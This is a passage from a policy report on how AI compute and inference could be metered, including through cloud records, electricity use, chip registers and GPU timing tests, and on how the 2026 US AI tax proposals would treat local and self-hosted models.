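A company that rents servers to run its own model buys no tokens, but the cloud provider still knows which account rented the chips and for how long. Ansari discusses Egan and Heim's proposal to go further and require know-your-customer checks, like those banks use to prevent money laundering. Cloud companies would verify who was renting large amounts of computing and keep records that regulators could inspect.

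Such checks suit training better than inference. A training customer is usually large, easy to identify and busy for a long time, whereas inference consists of many small requests, often sent by software. Providers link requests to accounts, but an account isn't the same as a verified identity. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and Google keeps its standard ones for 90, so an annual audit would come too late for most of them. An auditor could still count chip-hours from the bills alone, which companies normally keep for longer.

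Cloud records miss people who run models at home and companies that buy their servers outright. The records are also less reliable about location. A request can come from one country, go to a provider based in a second, and run in a third on chips from a company in a fourth. Providers log the region they send a request to, but Ansari points out that this doesn't prove where the chip was.

Chip-hours reveal less about people than prompts do, but they can still expose a company's plans. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of sensitive commercial and strategic information among the risks of governing compute. Identity checks would also take up small customers' time. A rule that applied only above a certain number of chip-hours would be less burdensome, but it would leave small self-hosting firms unrecorded.

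### Electricity shows large sites and hides small ones

Electricity readings would remain more useful than billing records after a shift to self-hosting, at least for large sites, because utilities meter a data centre whatever its owner does with it. Inference in homes would be harder to measure. A laptop that runs a model at 100 watts for an hour uses 0.1 kilowatt-hours, about enough to boil a litre of water in a kettle. A household smart meter could register that use, but its readings wouldn't show whether the laptop was running a language model or a video game. Readings detailed enough to support even a poor guess would also reveal when people were at home and awake.

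Even if tens of millions of people ran a model at home for an hour a day, the unmeasured electricity would be tiny compared with what data centres draw. An official worried about strain on power grids could ignore it and lose almost nothing.

Electricity use is a poor measure of output, however. In the idealised batching example, an H100 running an 8-billion-parameter model generates 209 tokens per second when serving one user and a total of 61,800 when serving 295. At the chip's rated 700 watts, a kilowatt-hour produces about 1 million tokens in the first case and 320 million in the second. Measuring the energy used by each request would help, but no provider in Ansari's survey reports it. Ansari expects the EU's energy-reporting rules for data centres to create a need for such figures soon.

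Metering large sites takes little administrative work because the meters are already there. The main privacy concern is commercial, since competitors can roughly estimate a site's capacity from its power use.

### A chip register counts chips, not use

A register gives only an upper limit on use. In the same idealised example, the limit for one H100 is 160 billion tokens in a 30-day month. The register wouldn't show how many tokens the chip actually generated, or whether it was used to train a model or forecast the weather instead.

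*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide register as part of a system for halting dangerous training runs. The system would also include a chain of custody for chips, customer checks and verification of a chip's location after its sale. The paper compares the system to taxation, in which laws define what people owe, employers withhold tax from wages, and auditors look for evasion afterwards. In that comparison, a register is like a list of employers. Auditors need the list to know where to look, but they can't calculate anyone's tax from it.

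The limit also holds only if the register is complete. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes large-scale chip smuggling that undermines American export controls. Smuggled chips would be missing from a register or listed in the wrong place.

The United States may soon require some tracking of exported AI chips. In early December 2026, congressional leaders cleared the Chip Security Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act would require a way to verify that the chips hadn't been diverted to forbidden destinations. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately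 that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

The bill leaves the method fairly open. The version a House committee passed 42–0 in March doesn't require chipmakers to add location tracking or a remote off switch, and it accepts some existing security practices, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Periodic on-site audits are one option. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that audits should instead be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection applies to any register that depends on inspections.

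The strictest option would require chips to respond to location signals. This would show roughly where a chip was, but not what it was running. The requirement also applies only to chips that are exported or change owners abroad. Most AI computing power is in the United States, so the act would leave most of the world's capacity untracked.

A register that included personal computers would be much harder to run. By Dunnmon and colleagues' figures, adding America's AI-capable computers to its data-centre chips would multiply the number of entries by six but raise registered peak capacity by only 37.5 percent. Tens of millions of households would have to report when they sold or threw away a laptop, and officials would still not know whether anyone had used it for AI.

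Most existing and proposed rules avoid this by applying only to large clusters. Executive Order 14110, since repealed, set a separate capacity threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for data centres, as Caputo explains. That takes about 100,000 H100s, far more than a company needs to run a model for its own staff.

### Could a chip reveal its own activity?

Counting use directly would require evidence from the chip. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out that even the H100 has no tamper-proof log of its use, and that whoever controls the host computer can reset or falsify the chip's activity counters. They also put little trust in sealed hardware, because researchers have repeatedly broken it. Ansari's more favourable rating is based on whether the technology is commercially available, so it doesn't contradict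 their view.

Monfared and colleagues instead try to infer activity from how quickly a graphics processor answers puzzles. Their memory test has four steps:

1. A remote checker fills much of the processor's fast memory with random data. On an H100, which has 80 GB, it used 60 GB.
2. At random moments, on average about once a minute, the checker sends new random numbers.
3. The processor has to combine these numbers with the stored data in an unpredictable order and send back a short digest of the result.
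4. The checker confirms that the digest is right and measures how long the answer took.

If the stored data has moved to the computer's slower main memory to make room for a large model, the answer arrives late. On the H100, the difference was more than 350 milliseconds, which made it easy to tell whether the data had moved. Running a 72-billion-parameter model pushed some of the data out and caused a visible delay, while smaller models caused less delay.

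Three other tests make the processor do calculations: a trial-and-error search, a chain of steps that must happen in order, and the multiplication of large matrices, which is also most of the work in a language model. A model running at the same time competes for the same circuits, so the tests take longer. On a T4, a small data-centre card, a 7-billion-parameter model slowed the search more than a 1.1-billion-parameter model did. On the H100, larger models also slowed the matrix test more.

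In ten-minute trials, the three calculation tests raised power use and noticeably reduced the number of tokens a language model could generate. The memory test had almost no effect on either, but it is designed to take up three-quarters of the H100's memory. It therefore seems better suited to chips that should be idle, for example under a treaty, than to chips serving customers.

This work is still far from a usable meter, even for data centres. Monfared and colleagues haven't set the response times that would count as suspicious, or measured how often the tests would raise false alarms or miss real activity. They present the tests as a source of clues and leave the rules for using them, and the protection of privacy, to later work.

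These tests are even further from working on consumer hardware. The experiments used two data-centre cards and no gaming cards, laptops or phones. In many laptops the processor and graphics share one pool of memory, which removes the speed difference the memory test relies on. Running a video game would also slow a computer's responses to the test, and an offline laptop couldn't respond at all. Even a 1 percent false-positive rate would matter, because testing 70 million American computers would lead to 700,000 false accusations.

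### When can a hardware count replace an inference count?

Ansari proposes relying more on hardware to address gaps in inference records. Twelve of the twenty inference mechanisms have a counterpart in the companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which covers twenty mechanisms for chips, data centres and cloud companies. In nine of these pairs, both mechanisms do much the same job. Token accounting, for example, corresponds to a cloud company's billing records. In the other three, the inference mechanism depends on the hardware one. For instance, a provider can't prove which country a request ran in unless someone can verify where the chip is.

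Ansari's conditional substitution principle describes when a regulator could use either mechanism in one of the nine pairs and get comparable coverage. Two conditions have to hold:

- The activity that the regulator cares about happens mostly at the stage where the regulator applies the mechanism.
- Developers have only limited room to replace training computation with inference computation, or the reverse.

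Ansari illustrates the second condition with a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> training operations if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10<sup>24</sup> if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. A rule based on training compute would cover only the first model. When either condition fails, Ansari gives more weight to the three mechanisms that depend on hardware evidence, since training and inference both need chips.

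Ansari says developers already make this trade at the frontier, so the second condition probably fails today. The principle also rests on reasoning about how the mechanisms work, not on a test with any real set of rules.

A cloud bill can replace a token record when a company moves its model to rented chips, but neither exists when someone runs a model on a laptop at home. For that case, Ansari falls back on governing the processor itself. Rules for data-centre chips don't cover a MacBook, and extending them to one would conflict with Sastry and colleagues' advice to leave small-scale computing alone.

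### Does compute governance survive local AI?

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Local AI Governance*, argues that current policies and safeguards wrongly assume AI will stay in large companies' data centres. Open models already run on personal computers, where regulators can't see them and users can remove their safety restrictions. Zvi Mowshowitz raised a similar problem in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, when GPT-4 was still a leading model. In reply to a proposed tax on requests to language models, he asked how anyone would check which of the world's computers were running one. He thought enforcement would require draconian worldwide monitoring, and preferred to target training runs or graphics processors.

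In the newsletter essay *The Chip, Not the Code*, Gretzinger concedes that inference on published weights can spread beyond any government's control. But training a frontier model in the first place takes tens of thousands of advanced chips wired together. On this view, the chokepoint for new frontier models is still the supply of chips and the places where they are used for training. Sastry and colleagues extend the argument to running models, because serving a model to many people also takes large clusters and a lot of power.

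These writers agree on more than it first appears. Mowshowitz and Gretzinger both consider training easier to watch than use, and nobody in the dispute claims that a regulator could see every laptop. How much that matters depends on what has to be counted:

| What might go uncounted | How likely is it? | Whose argument fits better |
|---|---|---|
| Most requests | Plausible, because devices can answer many everyday questions | Sokhansanj and Mowshowitz |
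| Most tokens | Unlikely through personal devices alone, because agents use so many. More likely if companies also self-host | Sastry and colleagues, for devices |
| Most computation | Unlikely while five companies own 71 percent of AI computing capacity | Sastry and colleagues |
| The most capable systems | Unlikely for closed models. Possible for published or stolen ones, since one copy is enough | Depends on who has the weights |

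Sokhansanj's statement that local models are only months behind is truer of the best open-weight models, which need a server, than of the models that fit on a home computer. When companies host those larger models themselves, the token records disappear, but the chips and electricity they use could still be measured.

Gretzinger treats training across distant sites as practically impossible, but Ansari cites methods that let sites train together while exchanging little data. Caputo also expects more companies to build frontier models if progress comes to depend less on ever larger training runs. Training would then still leave traces, but regulators would have more places and companies to watch.

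### Does the uncounted part matter for safety?

Most local use will probably be harmless, such as translating a menu or tidying up a letter. Token counts would reveal little about danger, because a harmful answer of 1,000 tokens is recorded the same way as a harmless one. Providers can limit misuse by filtering outputs and suspending accounts. A meter on a laptop would not add these outside controls, which local models lack, or prevent further training from removing a model's built-in safety behaviour.

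Harms that need a lot of computation are easier to notice, because someone running many thousands of capable agents at once would need a large number of chips and the power to run them. Other harms may need only one capable model and a patient user. Sastry and colleagues warn that small, specialised models could also be dangerous, for example in military use, and that governing compute won't be enough to deal with them.

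Frontier capabilities often take around a year to reach home computers, which gives governments some warning. They can test a frontier model while it still runs only in data centres to find out what people may later be able to run unobserved. But the warning is useful only if someone acts on it before a developer publishes a model with the same abilities.

Fixed thresholds for training compute would gradually stop covering models as capable as those they cover now. According to Ansari, the training computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. A capability that takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations now, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, would take about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> in three years. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want experts to revise the threshold regularly, lowering it when tests show that newer models can do as much with less computation.

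Most of Sokhansanj's remedies don't depend on metering compute. They include tracking where content came from, safer software environments for running models, oversight by open-source communities and limited protection from legal liability. These could help people who want to use local models responsibly but would do less about those who don't, because, as Sokhansanj acknowledges, technical safeguards fail when users control the code.

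## How would proposed AI taxes treat local inference?

None of the main federal proposals of 2026 would tax someone who runs a model at home for private use. They differ more in how they treat companies that run models on their own servers, because each would tax something different. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sorts the options by what is taxed and who pays, from data-centre operators and chip importers to AI companies and employers. Of three proposals before Congress, one is based on tokens and revenue, one on electricity, and one on receipts.

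### Tokens, electricity or receipts

Representative Greg Casar's H.R. 10044 comes closest to a tax on inference itself. It would tax companies that develop large foundation models or sell access to them, and spend the money on public jobs in fields such as child care and housing. Each company would owe either a percentage of the market value of the tokens its models process or a percentage of its revenue from AI services and certain deals with related companies, whichever is larger. PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, gives starting rates of 2 percent for tokens and 3 percent for revenue. Both rates would rise once unemployment, counting people who have given up looking for work, exceeds 5 percent.

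The starting rates are 3 percent of revenue or 2 percent of the tokens' market value, whichever is higher, so a company that sells all its tokens at market price always pays on revenue. The token calculation gives the higher tax only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue they bring in, as might happen with a free chatbot or a flat-rate subscription. According to TaxProf Blog, Casar told the New York Times that he chose the higher of the two so that companies couldn't lower their tax by redefining a token.

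The bill also covers some self-hosting. A company that deploys an open-weight model pays the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office. That condition will be hard to apply. A law firm that dismisses two paralegals after installing a model would presumably owe the tax, but a firm that installs one instead of hiring two paralegals might not. If either firm bought its tokens from OpenAI, OpenAI would owe the tax regardless of any effect on staffing. The tax office would also need the law firm's own logs to count the tokens it had processed.

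The tax would be small at these rates. In the comparison of coding agents described earlier, one developer's work cost $8,785 through Anthropic and $2,560 on a shared in-house server. If Anthropic passed on the full 3 percent, its bill would rise by $264. The 2 percent tax on in-house use would be $51, if the in-house cost is taken as the tokens' market value. Taxation would therefore add about $210 to the $6,225 saved by using the in-house server, which would hardly influence the choice between the two.

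Representative Andrea Salinas's H.R. 10102 would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on electricity used by data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. That implies 176 billion taxed kilowatt-hours a year, or an average load of 20 gigawatts. The tax would apply whether a data centre stores family photos or runs AI agents. A company could run about 70 servers with eight Nvidia B200 chips each before reaching 1 megawatt, not counting cooling, and few firms need that many to serve their own staff. Above the threshold, the tax would add only about 1.3 cents to an H100 hour that rents for $2, because the chip and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts.

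Senator Ron Wyden's proposal would tax data-centre operators on their gross receipts, which are what customers pay them, before costs. He published a white paper in August and had released a discussion draft with three other senators by late November, according to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026). A company that runs a model only for its own staff sells no data-centre services, so it has no receipts to tax. The August version also exempted corporate IT departments and "small" data centres, according to the Tax Foundation. However, it included a minimum tax for data-centre users with large enough assets and expenses, which might apply to the biggest self-hosting companies.

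The investor Mark Cuban would exempt local and open-source use from his proposed token tax altogether.

| Proposal | What it counts | A person's own laptop | A company's own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casar, H.R. 10044 | Token value or AI revenue | Untaxed | Taxed if an open-weight model reduces workforce costs |
| Salinas, H.R. 10102 | Data-centre electricity | Untaxed | Untaxed up to 1 megawatt |
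| Wyden, August version | Receipts from data-centre services | Untaxed | Mostly exempt |
| Irwin, Wu and Barez | Tokens sold to final users | Untaxed | An unsolved problem |

These proposals are all far from becoming law. Casar's bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), was introduced on 6 August and has been referred to two House committees. Both House bills will expire if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though their sponsors can reintroduce them.

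Their prospects may improve after that. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Wyden will chair the Senate's tax-writing committee. Fifty-six votes are too few to overcome a filibuster, but Faivre and Cen point out that major tax bills can pass with a simple majority through budget reconciliation. The president could still veto the result. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any AI laws uncertain under divided government. The law firm Akin thinks Congress is more likely to remove data centres' existing tax breaks than to pass Wyden's whole package. Removing them would make new data centres more expensive without metering any inference.

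### A token tax collected by cloud companies

The token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose is a percentage added to the provider's bill. At a rate of 10 percent, a provider would owe 10 cents on tokens sold for $1. The company whose chips run the model would collect the figures and report the tax to the government, because it has records of the computing and can check the model provider's claims. A company that provides a model and also runs it on its own chips would have the same duties.

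The check has up to three stages, each used if the one before it fails:

1. The compute provider tries to verify the number of tokens from outside, without access to the model's inner workings.
2. If it can't, the tax office charges a norm rate, based on the average number of tokens that this type of model uses per run.
3. If the norm rate doesn't work either, the model provider has to open its records of the generating process to an outside auditor.

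The first stage is difficult because a provider can split the same text into tokens in several valid ways, substitute a cheaper model, or hide reasoning tokens. The second stage removes the reward for underreporting, but it relies on an average, which is a poor guide because agents' jobs vary so much. In Zhu and colleagues' data, a few very large coding sessions pulled up the average, so a norm based on it would overcharge most sessions and greatly undercharge those few. Irwin and colleagues rate token taxes as highly auditable but concede that the first two stages are unsolved research problems. Only the third stage would work for now, and companies would resist it most because they want to protect their intellectual property.

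A tax office may not need to count tokens, because it can check a 10 percent tax on the bill against invoices, like any other sales tax. It would need to count them if the tax were a fixed sum per token or if the provider gave tokens away.

A company that hosts its own model receives no invoice for inference. Irwin and colleagues describe a company that avoids the tax by running an open-weight model internally, where the government can't see it. They leave the solution to further research but suggest chip registers and signed evidence from the hardware. Neither can yet count tokens on an office server.

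Their plan would tax only final consumption and exempt tokens that a business uses as an input, as when one company sells a chatbot to another. Economists generally favour such exemptions because taxes on inputs distort how firms produce things. But a firm that replaces staff with AI is using tokens as an input, so the exemption would leave much of the activity that the tax is meant to offset untaxed. The self-hosting company would also seem to owe nothing on tokens for internal work, even if it bought them from a provider. A person chatting with a model on a laptop at home clearly escapes the tax, since that use would otherwise be taxed as final consumption.

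*Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026) calls for a higher tax rate on AI used by big corporations than on AI used by individuals. The higher corporate rate better fits Casar's aim of protecting jobs, but it makes self-hosting a much larger gap in the tax, because big corporations are the customers most able to run their own servers.

### Taxing the chip or taxing its use

A government can tax hardware or its use. Ramzanali's list includes two taxes on hardware, one on computer equipment and one on AI chips that cross a border. The taxes proposed by Casar and by Irwin and colleagues fall on use. According to Faivre and Cen, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood consider taxes on capital, compute and tokens. Irwin and colleagues follow them in preferring a tax on final consumption, because it doesn't discourage people from saving or from investing in AI.

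The two kinds of tax would push inference in opposite directions. If a government added 10 percent to the price of every AI machine, the buyer of Nvidia's $4,699 DGX Spark would pay $470 in tax, however much they used it. Running an 8-billion-parameter model constantly for four years, the machine would generate 4.8 billion tokens, and the tax would come to 10 cents per million. If the owner used it for only 72 minutes a day over the same period, the tax would come to $1.96 per million. A data centre would pay far less per token under the same tax, because it processes many requests at once and keeps its machines busy. A hardware tax that covered personal devices would therefore be another reason to leave inference in the data centre.

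Most hardware proposals would probably not cover personal devices. Ramzanali lists data-centre operators and chip importers and exporters as those who would pay chip taxes. If a tax covered only data-centre chips, a small firm could avoid it by running a 27-billion-parameter model on a gaming card. A hardware tax would still cover a bank that buys data-centre chips for its own use, whereas a tax on token sales would not.

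### Would a 10 percent tax move inference onto devices?

A tax on hosted tokens changes the cheapest choice only for people who are already close to break-even. If hosted tokens cost P, the same work on one's own hardware costs C, the tax rate is t, and the provider passes the whole tax on, the tax tips the choice when

P < C < P × (1 + t)

A 10 percent tax on hosted inference would give a new cost reason to switch to local inference only to users whose own hardware costs up to 10 percent more than hosting. At Casar's starting rate of 3 percent, that limit is 3 percent. The limit is lower if the provider absorbs part of the tax.

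The table applies this to three users. The first two are considering buying a Spark to run Llama 3.1 8B. Their figures are for one million output tokens and four million prompt tokens at the most expensive host compared earlier. The third is a hypothetical company with a large monthly bill.

| User | Own hardware | Hosted | Hosted, with 10% tax | Tax rate that would tip the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
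| Spark, 72 minutes a day | $20.30 | $1.10 | $1.21 | about 1,750% |
| Spark, constant use | $1.34 | $1.10 | $1.21 | 22% |
| Company, per month | $10,500 | $10,000 | $11,000 | 5% |

The first user is so far from break-even that no plausible tax would change their decision. For the second, the tax shortens the payback period from just over 5 years to about 4.5, which is still longer than the four years over which the owner writes off the machine. Only the company switches to local inference. It then spends $500 a month more than before the tax, and the government collects nothing from it instead of the expected $1,000. Economists call this kind of waste deadweight loss, and Irwin and colleagues want it modelled before anyone sets a rate.

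People who already own a good computer are often close to break-even too, because they pay only for electricity. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a 10 percent tax would make the best M4 Max laptop cheaper than the cheapest hosts, but only by a cent per million output tokens. Hardly anyone would change their habits to save that amount.

Falling prices would also quickly offset the increase from a one-off tax. At the rate Gundlach and colleagues measured, hosted prices would return to their pre-tax level after two or three weeks. Hosting would still be more expensive than it would be without the tax, but a customer comparing this month's bill with last month's might not notice.

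Buying from a foreign provider is an easier way to avoid the tax than buying a machine. If a host abroad sells the same open-weight model at the pre-tax price and doesn't collect the tax, all three users in the table save money by choosing it. The company would pay $10,000, less than it would pay for either the taxed host or its own server, and would need no new equipment. Companies with confidential files might still prefer their own servers.

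Whether serving customers from abroad avoids the tax depends on what is taxed. Salinas and Wyden would tax data centres in the United States, so a foreign data centre serving American customers would owe nothing. Irwin and colleagues would tax tokens where the user is billed, so on paper moving abroad would not avoid the tax. This would also give countries without AI companies a share of the revenue. But the compute provider would collect the tax, and a government has little power over a provider that operates entirely abroad. The government could require foreign sellers to register and pay, as many countries do for value-added tax on digital services, but small sellers could ignore the rule and powerful governments might object to it. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs against European countries over their digital services taxes, and suggest that groups of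 countries adopt a token tax together.

### Objections to taxing AI at all

Most critics would oppose these taxes even if every token could be counted perfectly. In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, the technology policy think tank ITIF argues that a tax would slow productivity growth, push investment abroad, do little to protect the tax base, and address mass unemployment that ITIF considers very unlikely. On the tax base, ITIF calculates that labour's share of income, now about 57 percent, would have to drop by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue fell. The share has fallen by only about 0.1 percent a year over the past 73 years. Such a drop would be unprecedented, but it could still happen if AI does what its developers predict.

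Casar accepts that his tax may slow AI adoption by large companies and calls this "a feature as much as a bug", because workers would have more time to adapt. On China, he says American workers gain nothing from winning a race in which they lose their jobs. If the predicted job losses never come, the tax rate would stay low, but the tax would still raise $3 billion for every $100 billion of AI revenue. The computer scientist Serena Booth, quoted by Casar's office, is therefore only partly right that the tax would raise little in that case.

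In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, written for Brookings, the economists Gordon and Patel argue that an AI tax can't both slow AI down and raise much money, because a tax that deters use shrinks its own base. They would tax income from capital more heavily instead. Official projections put federal debt at 175 percent of GDP by 2056, up from 101 percent today. Even the most favourable AI scenario they cite leaves it near 126 percent, and they doubt that a narrow tax on AI would make much difference to the debt.

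According to ICLE, the economist Brian Albrecht argues that compute taxes fall on goods used to make other goods, and that their base is too narrow and too mobile to raise meaningful revenue. Local inference makes the base more mobile, since computation can move to an office server as well as to another country. But by the arithmetic above, a tax of a few percent gives very few customers a reason to move their computation.

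Critics of Wyden's plan mainly object to taxing receipts. Cato Institute (2026) argues that such a tax takes the largest share of profit from the least profitable data centres. Its example is a firm with $220 million in revenue and a 15 percent profit margin. A 1 percent tax on receipts, a rate used here only for illustration, would take $2.2 million, or about 7 percent of that firm's profit. If the margin were 5 percent, the tax would take 20 percent of profit. Casar sees an advantage in taxing AI companies before they make a profit, because employers may have dismissed workers by then.

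To avoid discouraging innovation, Irwin and colleagues would exempt companies below a revenue threshold and phase the tax in only when AI profits become very large. This would protect young companies, but it would also leave small hosts of open-weight models untaxed, so a customer could avoid the tax by switching to a smaller seller without buying any hardware.

### Objections about measurement

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, raises another objection that matters even to people who want to tax AI. He questions how anyone would identify a single token or robot (Bloomberg Government, *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, 2026). The problem is manageable for hosted models, because a tax on the value of sales doesn't depend on how a token is defined. In May, Casar wanted to measure tokens along with the computing power used to train and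 run models. His August bill replaces computing power with revenue, which accountants already know how to audit.

The data-centre proposals are also unclear about which sites they cover. Tax Foundation notes that a related bill from Senator Mark Warner, which would remove a tax break for AI data centres, doesn't explain how to determine whether a site meets its 20 percent AI threshold. Wyden's August paper left terms such as "internet infrastructure" undefined. The wording could determine whether a company's server room counts as an exempt IT department or a taxable data centre, so firms would have reason to arrange their servers to fit the exemption.

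A tax on operations (FLOPs) would avoid arguments about tokens, and Irwin and colleagues concede that it may be easier to audit. They prefer a token tax because a more efficient model would incur less FLOP tax for the same work, but they are open to combining the two. Neither tax would reach inference on a laptop, where nobody counts tokens or operations.

Local inference could reduce tax revenue by a larger share than it reduces taxable token use. If everything except coding and agent tasks moved from OpenRouter to devices, the service would lose about a third of its tokens, but a tax on its sales would lose 43.5 percent of its revenue, based on Borri and colleagues' spending figures. A tax of the size now under discussion would not cause such a shift by itself, but free models built into phones and laptops might.

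Taxes on profits or on employers avoid the problem because they don't depend on where a model runs. A bank that replaces staff with an open-weight model on its own servers may have no token bill, but its savings appear in its profits. Gordon and Patel's proposal would tax those savings, and so might the automation taxes on Ramzanali's list, which employers would pay. But a tax on profits can't single out gains from AI. Irwin and colleagues also point out that multinational companies already avoid such taxes by moving intangible assets to low-tax countries.
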